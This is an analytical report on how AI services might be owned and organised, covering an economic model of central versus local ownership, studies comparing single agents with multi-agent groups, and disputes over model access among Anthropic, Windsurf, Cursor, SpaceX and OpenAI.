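Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest under central ownership, because it can earn something from the cafés even without the managers and also benefits from the multiplier when only one manager cooperates. If λ is greater than 1 + 3α, all three parties invest more under central ownership. This raises the total surplus, because each party pays the full cost of its investment but receives only part of the benefit, and so would otherwise invest too little.

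Suppose α is 0.2, so that a manager alone can achieve a fifth of what the manager and headquarters achieve with one café. Central ownership is then better if λ exceeds 1.6. If *P* is $60, local ownership gives the manager $10 from the second term and $6 from the third, or $16 in all. Central ownership gives $10 multiplied by λ, which is $18 if λ is 1.8. The threshold for λ rises from 1 when α is 0 (the manager needs headquarters for everything) to 4 when α is 1 (the manager doesn't need headquarters at all).

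If λ is only 1.5, the manager gets $15 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership, so the condition fails. Central ownership may still be better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters still invests more when it owns the cafés, and its investment may be worth much more than the small amount that the managers hold back. Showing that local ownership is better would require comparing the effects of all three investments.

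Coordination plays a narrower role in this model than the multiplier's name suggests. All three parties eventually cooperate and use the cafés together under either form of ownership. Central ownership helps because headquarters and one manager could use both cafés even if the other manager refused to cooperate, which changes what each party can expect from bargaining. The model doesn't measure whether a single decision-maker would run the cafés better than three parties who have reached an agreement.

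### Knowledge that cannot leave the manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add local knowledge to the model to represent Hayek's argument. Each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which at first the manager can't pass on. Headquarters can still own both cafés, but with only one manager's cooperation, it can use only one of them. The second café then adds nothing, so the multiplier disappears from the manager's reward.

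In the numerical example, the manager's reward under central ownership falls to $10, whatever the value of λ, while under local ownership it stays at $16. Headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, because it can't run either café without a manager. Local ownership is therefore better no matter how valuable coordination is.

AI can change this result by making the knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but the authors think Walmart's headquarters can now know more than the shopkeeper by analysing detailed sales data. If headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

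Headquarters must also be able to use everything it learns. In a larger version of the model, it can deal with only *K* of the *N* cafés at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 40 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can deal with ten, a λ above about 4.8 is sufficient for central ownership. If AI lets headquarters deal with all 40, the threshold falls to about 1.2. A λ below the threshold doesn't rule out central ownership in either case.

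Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of the market has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. The cookie company is the more relevant example because decisions there moved from shops to headquarters. A rising market share can have many causes, and most of the increase came before companies used language models.

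### Forces that favour local control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why decisions might stay local even with very capable AI. Some information is hard to record, such as a customer's expression or the feel of a material. AI also has less data on rare cases, which are often the most important for safety. The advantages of local decision-making shrink as AI improves, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect them to cover less and less of the economy.

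Distance is a more permanent obstacle. A message can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. On Earth, trading systems and military drones face the same problem because they may have to react within milliseconds. Contracts between AI systems will also remain incomplete, because nobody can list everything that might happen, and the systems will create new possibilities. The paper therefore suggests that separate AI agents may need the right to decide matters that their contracts don't cover.

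Laws and preferences can also keep control dispersed. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may want a human judge even if an AI would reach the same verdict. Local control can also be useful when conditions change quickly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation, but not necessarily a steady or rapid increase.

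AI can also transfer knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb points out that a franchise often keeps its most valuable skills at headquarters, including marketing and supply management, and that a manual already covers many local decisions. If AI gave a café owner the skills of headquarters, the owner might leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make local ownership possible where it wasn't before, but they expect central ownership to keep its advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

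Goldfarb also notes that companies can coordinate without a common owner. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers tools for payments, deliveries and analysis, while the sellers decide what to sell. This argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. If several developers offer competing models, each will find it harder to control the businesses that rely on its model.

### Model owners and service developers

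Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model can be adapted to companies that build AI services, although they don't apply it to them. Headquarters would be a platform owner that supplies a general model and an orchestrator. The managers would be two developers, one with a fraud detector and the other with a system that estimates repair costs. Central ownership would mean the platform owner buys both services.

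In this version, λ measures how much more valuable an improvement to the detector becomes when the same company also controls the repair estimator. λ could be large if the two services together catch inflated repair bills that neither would notice alone. Local autonomy, α, measures how much of the improvement's value the developer could earn without the platform. If λ is 1.8 and α is 0.2, the condition for central ownership holds. If a common standard then lets the developer sell the detector through other platforms, raising α to 0.5, the condition fails because it now requires λ to exceed 2.5. Central ownership could still be better, but only if the platform owner's investments matter enough to outweigh the developers' weaker incentives.

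The platform owner can also influence α. It might change its interfaces often or restrict access to its AI model, and AI companies have already had disputes over access. The developer would then depend more on the platform, and a merger would look more efficient. The economic model doesn't capture this, because it treats α as a fixed feature of the business and assumes that the parties choose the form of ownership that benefits them most as a group. A platform owner with market power may instead choose the form that benefits itself.

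The developer of the fraud detector may also have local knowledge, such as experience of which garages tend to exaggerate damage. If this knowledge stays with the developer's staff, the platform owner gains little by buying the software, so separate ownership is better under the model. But, as noted earlier, the owner of an orchestrator can use its records of customers' requests to build a rival service. The model assumes that the parties agree in advance who will own the knowledge, whereas a platform owner that learns it from records may pay nothing, which leaves developers with less reason to discover anything new. Services could therefore come under one owner without a merger, because independent developers give up.

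Even where the condition holds, the model predicts only one kind of integration, common ownership. The incentives in the model apply to the people and companies that develop a service, such as a fraud detector, not to the service itself.

AI could also weaken the arguments both for and against merging by doing more of the development itself. If AI systems write the software and work equally well for any owner, a merger does less harm because it discourages fewer people. Hold-up is also less of a threat when adapting a service is cheap. If the developer in the first example could adapt its detector for 6 instead of 60, an even split of the 100 would leave it with a profit of 44, even without a second model as an alternative. Hold-up would then matter mainly for investments that remain expensive and hard to reuse, such as a data centre built for one customer.

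## Whether one system performs better than several

A company that owns several AI services still has to decide whether to run them as one system. Ngo expected handovers between services to lose information, while Drexler replied that whatever coordinates skills inside an agent should work equally well between services. Researchers have since tested parts of this disagreement on language models by comparing one agent with several, general models with specialised ones, and joint training with separate training. The results of these three comparisons needn't agree, because a group of agents can beat a single agent even when they all run the same general model.

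### Parallel and sequential work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised group, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In a decentralised group, the agents debate with one another, and a hybrid group does both. In an independent group, the agents work alone until a final step combines their answers. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

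| Task | One agent | Central group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

The last column slightly overstates the groups' performance, since a company wouldn't know in advance which kind of group would do best. The results for software repairs and command-line tasks are also imprecise, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each type.

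Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and an orchestrator then combines what they find. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. By the same reasoning, an insurer might use several agents to assess forty cars after a hailstorm, but a single agent to negotiate one disputed repair.

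An orchestrator can also catch mistakes. Single agents forgot facts they had established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for central groups. But hybrid groups misunderstood messages or disagreed about who was doing what in 12.4% of cases, a kind of failure that a single agent can't have. Ngo and Drexler had disagreed about whether the extra checks were worth the extra handovers, and here that depended on the task. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, several agents did 0.3% worse than one.

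Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that groups of agents tend to help less when a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the tasks, but there are exceptions. The best group outperformed a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45%, and centrally coordinated groups did worse than a single agent at command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below it. The study's formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but these came from the same six sets of tasks used to develop it. The formula was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new kind of task, which is what a company would usually need.

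### Comparisons at equal cost

Several agents usually need more computation than one, and a single agent would also benefit from more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for separating the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more computation. Suppose a group of agents spends 10 cents on each insurance claim. To show that the group is better, a researcher has to compare it with a single agent that spends at least 10 cents. To show that the group isn't better, it is enough to compare it with a single agent that spends 10 cents or less.

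This rule makes the losses in Kim and colleagues' study more convincing than the gains. They describe the budgets as equal in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, but the groups took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent and completed at most 63% as many tasks per thousand tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the groups' gain in financial analysis, but not their worse results in Minecraft.

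*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six programs that automatically design groups of agents with simple voting, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is used. The tests used four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and covered science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research. Voting usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where groups running the two strongest models did significantly better. Half of the 14 workflows designed by one program were themselves a form of voting, since they just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

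In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks and repeated the experiment three times. A single agent solved 76.7% of the problems. Five of the six groups of agents did worse, including one that used 4.3 times as many tokens. On 371 school mathematics problems, discussion in that group changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones. The sixth group solved 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent, so the extra tokens may have produced the gain.

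The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to search the web and read files. Jarvis, a group of agents that plans a task and hands the pieces to separate executors, had trailed the single agent by seven percentage points on the ten benchmarks. On GAIA it answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, against 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran this test only once, but the result suggests that a group can sometimes perform better while using fewer tokens.

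Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single attempt by one agent, but 53 of these advantages disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with several attempts or a matched budget. The gap was only 1.2 points where the researchers had matched a specific resource. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of groups, so the average doesn't represent the whole literature. It also doesn't independently confirm the findings of Kim and colleagues or Jwalapuram and colleagues, because it includes their results.

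Companies care about time as well as tokens, so an insurer that compared only token bills could miss a delay that matters to its customers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single agents in an industrial maintenance contest used nearly twice as many tokens as groups of agents, but the tasks for groups took the longest. The single agents and the groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show which design is better.

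### Long records and lossy handovers

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for using one agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a group makes from *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

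A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so the insurer's payment calculator couldn't make up for a record that left out the unusual paint. The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of all the information it has.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent group on questions that require several facts, giving the agent and each group the same budget for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, and the best group 38.0%. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. The comparison was less evenly matched for Google's Gemini models, because a single Gemini agent often wrote much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while groups wrote more.

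In practice, models often make more mistakes as the text in front of them gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when this matters more than the information lost in handovers. They measure each loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses from successive steps add up. In a simplified version of their model, each completed step adds *a* to the loss at every later step, and each handover between agents costs *h*. Over *L* steps, a single agent accumulates an extra loss of

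*a*(1 + 2 + … + (*L* − 1)) = *aL*(*L* − 1)/2.

If a fresh agent does each step instead, there are *L* − 1 handovers, which cost *h*(*L* − 1). The group therefore does better when

*L* > 2*h*/*a*.

If *a* is 0.002 and *h* is 0.02, the group does better on tasks of more than 20 steps. On a ten-step task, the single agent loses 0.09 and the group loses 0.18. On a hundred-step task, the single agent loses 9.9 and the group loses about 2. If long records cause no trouble, *a* is zero and the single agent always does better.

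Anchan and Sen tested their full model with an open-weight model that kept a running balance for ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Some transactions referred back to earlier ones, so any handover had to preserve the amounts needed later. From the losses they measured, they predicted that a group of agents handling five transactions each would outperform a single agent on ledgers of about ten transactions or more. The group did better at all three lengths, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers short enough for the single agent to win, and they used only one small model.

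In another of their tests, the effect of a long record depended on what counted as a mistake. They placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before some arithmetic problems. The model got about 6% of the answers wrong with or without this text, but adding it made the model leave out the required answer line in 25.5% of cases, up from none. A person could still find the right number in most of those replies, but a payment program that expected a fixed format would reject them.

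Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that suits dividing the work among agents. The system has to search long tables of share prices for the dates on which several investors could have reached a profit target, and then compare the investors. With voting, GPT-5 solved 57.0% of these problems. The researchers also designed a division of the work by hand. One agent turned the question into a fixed structure, and for each investor a second agent extracted the prices and a third did the calculations. An ordinary computer program passed the work between them and chose the winner. With this arrangement, GPT-5 solved 96.5% of the problems, and Anchan and Sen give the cost as $555, compared with $478 for voting. The groups of agents that other programs designed automatically gained at most 6.6 points.

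This experiment is the closest of these to Drexler's services, because each agent had a bounded job and people had fixed the interfaces. It supports his view that good interfaces can improve performance as well as oversight. However, the designers had created the task, so they knew exactly how it divided. An insurer could divide up routine claims work in a similar way, but it would have to redesign the division whenever the work changed.

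### Agents with different information

Several agents can help when no single agent can have all the information, but only if they tell one another what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small language model a choice between four candidates. All five copies received some evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also received part of the evidence for the right one. After debating, the group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out some of its private evidence. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

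Stronger models have trouble coordinating too. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Each agent's changes could interfere with the other's, which is similar to the problem encapsulation is meant to solve. The results are a better guide to agents working on one component than to services separated by a stable interface.

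The number of agents also matters. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, groups using an older Gemini model did best with seven agents and worse with more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, although total token use kept rising as the groups grew.

### Several copies of one model

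Most of these groups consist of copies of one model, which run separately but share the same training. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about services that different developers trained for different jobs.

If all the agents in a group run the same model, one agent can often play every role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this on coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, mainly with GPT-4o mini. One agent performed about as well as the groups. It also cost less, because a model can store its calculations about text it has already processed. Four agents that separately read a 10,000-token claim file process 40,000 tokens, while a single agent can read the file once and reuse those calculations for all four roles.

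*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gives three conditions for a single agent to reproduce a group exactly:

- the agents can take turns without losing information;
- they share one history and have no private information;
- they all use the same model.

An insurer might not want to meet the second condition. It may keep medical records away from the service that writes to a repair garage, and it would have to give up that protection to get the full saving from combining the services.

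### The effect of stronger models

It is hard to predict how these results will change as models improve. On the share-price task, dividing the work carefully raised GPT-5's score by almost 40 percentage points but raised the older GPT-4o's only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because GPT-4o made too many mistakes even on the small pieces. A model may therefore need a certain level of ability before dividing the work helps.

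Better models can also make separation unnecessary. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested systems that turn written requirements into formal descriptions of software. Using several agents raised the share of descriptions with valid syntax from 50% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4, and from 0% to 80% for Qwen3-max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid syntax every time as a single agent. The tests had only ten runs for each arrangement, but the difference between models is large.

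In Anchan and Sen's model, better use of long records reduces *a* and so increases the number of steps at which a group starts to outperform a single system. If a new AI model halved *a* in the earlier example, that number would rise from 20 to 40. But companies may also give better AI models longer tasks. If the typical task grew from 15 steps to 60, a company would have more reason to divide it among several systems, even with the better model.

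The benchmarks offer little evidence about such long tasks. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, while an agent that chases missing paperwork might work on one claim for three weeks. Over that time, a single agent would build up a much longer record, but a group would also have more chances to lose track of what its members had agreed.

### Small orchestrators and large general models

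Groups of weaker models struggle to beat the strongest general models. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with voting reliably beat the best groups built on GPT-4o, while using less than half the tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, groups that mixed strong and weak models with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups made up entirely of strong models. Neither experiment tested models trained for narrow jobs, so both are better evidence about weaker models than about specialists.

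Specialisation looks more useful for deciding which model should do the work. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes an orchestrator with eight billion weights, small for a language model, that calls larger models and other tools. At any given budget, it scored higher than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and another large model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Claude Opus 4.1 sent most of its calls to GPT-5, while the small orchestrator had learned to choose more selectively. But it still relied on large models, so the result doesn't show that specialists can replace them.

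An orchestrator also needs some general ability. *SciOrch* (2026) trained one to divide scientific questions among 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A version with four billion weights couldn't produce valid ways to divide the questions, so the final version adapted a general model with eight billion weights that handles both text and images. The orchestrator was small, but its knowledge wasn't narrow. This fits Drexler's later view that companies will adapt general models to focused tasks.

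The best model to use depends on the task. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained an orchestrator to choose between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. *xRouter* (2025) trained a model to either answer a question itself or pass it to another model, with a reward that accounted for both success and cost.

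Suppose an insurer pays 1 cent for a small model to read a claim and 10 cents for a large one. If the small model reads 75% of the claims, the average cost falls from 10 cents to 3.25 cents. But if the small model makes extra mistakes on 2% of the claims it reads, and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the mistakes add an average of 7.5 cents per claim. That brings the total to 10.75 cents, so it would be cheaper to use the large model for every claim. Small models are therefore most attractive where mistakes are cheap to fix or easy to detect.

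A company can also use a large model to train a small one. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (2026) describes a chatbot for car buyers in which five agents share one model but have different information and tools. One request may pass through several rounds of planning, and delays and costs add up quickly, so the developers trained a smaller model to imitate the large one. The specialised product needs the general model only during training.

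### Training across the interfaces

Earlier, Shah argued that end-to-end training would favour integrated systems. Language agents exchange words, so a developer can't simply trace an error in the final payment back through their messages and adjust each stage. Reinforcement learning offers another way, in which the system attempts the same task several times and a score rewards the better attempts. If attempt *i* scores *R*ᵢ and the average score is *R̄*, a simple training signal is

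*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*.

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an insurer's system attempts one claim four times and gets the payment right twice. Scoring 1 for a correct payment and 0 for a wrong one gives an average of 0.5. Training then makes every message in the two successful attempts more likely and every message in the other two less likely. The document reader can learn from the final payment even though nobody has graded the record it produced. But it may also be penalized for a good record that the payment calculator misused.

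Several recent methods try to assign credit more accurately. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) trains a planner by trying several ways to divide a task and several plans for each division. Suppose one division scores 1.0 and 0.6 with its two plans, and another scores 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the planner learns to prefer the first division and, within it, the plan that scored 1.0. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes a single choice, such as which model does one job, and compares the results with and without the change.

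These methods can leave the other agents unchanged. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), an early example called Puppeteer trained only the orchestrator, and the skills of the existing agents limited its gains. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters. In their mixed groups with an orchestrator, using strong models as the other agents helped more than using a strong model as the orchestrator.

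*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its assistants together, using the same weights for both. A separate judge estimates whether each assistant's report helped, so that training doesn't penalise a helpful report when the group fails or reward a harmful one when the group succeeds. If the estimate is uncertain, the assistant gets the same credit as the group. The main agent can then learn to give better instructions while the assistants learn to write more useful reports.

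Su and Wu proved, according to Anchan and Sen, that training several agents takes fewer examples when their subtasks are independent, but that errors passing from one agent to another add a penalty when the subtasks depend on each other. The insurer's letter writer and fraud detector might therefore work well when trained separately. Joint training could help its document reader and payment calculator more, because the calculator uses the reader's output.

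Ownership affects which kind of training is possible. A company can train its own orchestrator to use rented models, as in *SciOrch*, but it normally can't change their weights. Joint training can also make a part harder to replace, even if the interface looks the same. For example, the document reader may learn to write records that suit only one payment calculator.

*AgentArk* (2026) goes further by training one model to reproduce the reasoning of a whole group. It tests three methods, in which the model learns from the group's final answer and the reasoning behind it, from the different lines of reasoning the agents produced, or from the way they criticised and revised one another's work. The aim is to keep the benefits of discussion without running several agents each time.

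Training one model to imitate a group of AI systems can save money, depending partly on how often the model is used. Suppose an insurer pays 12 cents a claim to run the group and 2 cents a claim to run the single model, which costs $100,000 to train. The insurer recovers the training cost after a million claims, provided that the single model is as accurate as the group. If new rules or new kinds of fraud force the insurer to retrain the model every 200,000 claims at the same price, keeping the group is cheaper.

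## What AI companies have merged and what they have kept apart

A company can train services together only if it has access to them. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies fought over access most openly in the market for coding tools. A coding tool lets a programmer ask a language model to write, test and correct software. It combines the model with a harness, a program that supplies files and instructions, runs commands and selects the model's next input. Some companies that make models also sell coding tools, so they supply models to their own competitors.

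### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, sold a coding tool that could run models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. It competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. In spring 2025, news reports said OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, Windsurf didn't get direct access to them. Three other coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, apparently did, according to the news site The American Bazaar.

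In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing most access to its older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Windsurf then stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users, who could still connect through their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Other companies that host Claude gave Windsurf some capacity for the older models, but they could help only as far as Anthropic allowed, and *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest, notes that Windsurf still lacked Claude 4.

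Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that, as far as anyone outside knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time. OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company.

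Plain competition explains Anthropic's decision best. A hold-up fits less well, because the supplier would threaten to withdraw to get better terms, whereas Windsurf said it was willing to pay for the capacity and Anthropic preferred not to sell. Double markup explains the decision even less, because a supplier worried about lost sales would want Windsurf to sell more. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude's output away from OpenAI, which is plausible but isn't one of the reasons Kaplan gave.

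The shortage of computing power makes the motive harder to isolate. Suppose Anthropic charges $100 for computation that costs it $60. If it has idle computers, refusing a customer loses it $40. If its computers are full, it can sell the same computation to someone else and lose nothing. A shortage therefore reduces the cost of turning away a competitor, so Kaplan's two reasons support each other.

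The episode doesn't show any of the four kinds of integration. OpenAI's plan would have led to common ownership, but Anthropic's decision only ended a supply arrangement.

### Cursor's own models

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, also began as a customer of the model makers. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that Cursor was one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted it to be "neutral infrastructure", the technology site tbreak reported. By early 2026 Cursor was competing with both OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that both suppliers offered cheap flat-rate plans for their own products, which left Cursor little freedom to set its prices.

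Suppose Cursor pays a model's developer $60 a month to handle a heavy user's requests, and handling them costs the developer $30. The developer can sell its own coding tool to that user for $40 a month and make $10. Cursor would lose $20 at that price. If Cursor can train a model that handles the same requests for $35, it can charge $40 and make $5.

In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, the research firm Sacra estimates that Cursor's gross margin was about −20%, so it spent around $120 to supply every $100 of sales. Double markup requires both companies to charge more than their costs. If Sacra is right, Cursor had no markup, and the only one left to remove was its suppliers'. Cursor could avoid paying that by building its own model, without merging.

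Cursor released its first agentic coding model, Composer, in late 2025. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano argues in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model's weights have limited capacity, so Cursor gains by devoting all of it to software engineering. Cursor trained the next version, Composer 1.5, with more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which became known only after the launch. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and Cursor did the rest. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

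Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence of general quality, but this one probably reflects the job Cursor wanted the model to do. Composer fits Drexler's later account of services well, because Cursor adapted a general model to a narrower task.

Composer also gave Cursor a fallback. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer with a usable second model could demand better terms from the first model's provider, even if it never switched. Composer could give Cursor the same leverage even if it were slightly worse than Claude. Composer is also a limited example of joint training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as the native model for Cursor's environment. Training a model for one harness can make the two work better together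 and make either harder to replace.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

In April 2026 Cursor announced that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train its models in data centres belonging to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI developer, xAI, two months earlier, and it put its computing capacity at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor reportedly dropped a funding round because of the deal.

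SpaceX signed the agreement to buy Cursor in June after "jointly training a model" with it, The Stack reports. The two companies introduced that model, Grok 4.5, in July. The purchase closed on 14 August, and Cursor said that access to SpaceX's computers would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

Hold-up theory helps explain why SpaceX wanted an option to buy Cursor. Suppose the joint work raised Cursor's value from $60 billion to $80 billion. Without the option, Cursor's owners could ask SpaceX for the full $80 billion, including the value SpaceX's own computers had helped create. With the option, SpaceX would still pay $60 billion, and it could walk away if the work failed. This protected SpaceX more than Cursor, although Cursor could at least train its models in the meantime. But buyers also use options when they haven't decided whether to buy, so the option doesn't prove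 that SpaceX feared a hold-up.

The $60 billion price, which SpaceX paid in its own shares, also became easier to afford. Sacra estimates that it equaled about 5% of SpaceX's market value in April and about 2% when SpaceX exercised the option. This gave SpaceX a reason to buy that was unrelated to how well the two companies' AI systems worked together.

Sacra sees the deal mainly as an exchange of computing power for data. When a programmer corrects a model's code, the correction shows what the model should have written, and Cursor had a huge number of such corrections. That explains why the companies wanted to cooperate, but not why one had to own the other, since they had already trained a model together under a contract. Ownership may have made the arrangement more secure and prevented arguments over who owned the results.

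Competition for customers mattered too. Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the deal's closing and the end of September, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites a SpaceX filing. Combining data, computers and a product with many users explains the deal better than double markup does, but the public evidence doesn't show how much weight SpaceX gave to each.

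The purchase created common ownership but didn't combine Cursor's models with SpaceX's. "Jointly training a model" meant that the two companies worked on a single model, not that they trained separate services together. Composer 2.5 was still based on Kimi, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Cursor offered customers Grok 4.5 as another model to choose.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and said Musk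 had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave. The market research firm IDC (2026) notes that the withdrawal strengthened Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI extended the deadline when it came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models available. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

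The return fits OpenAI's stated worry better than a wish to weaken a competitor. A stricter contract would reduce the danger of SpaceX misusing the output of OpenAI's models, while a company that only wanted to hurt Cursor would have let the deadline pass. OpenAI's conduct also looks more like hold-up than Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf does, because OpenAI threatened to withdraw and then obtained better terms. Whether it was hold-up depends on what those terms were. Protection against a new owner with a history of disputes would be a reasonable request, but a much higher price would suggest that OpenAI had exploited Cursor's dependence.

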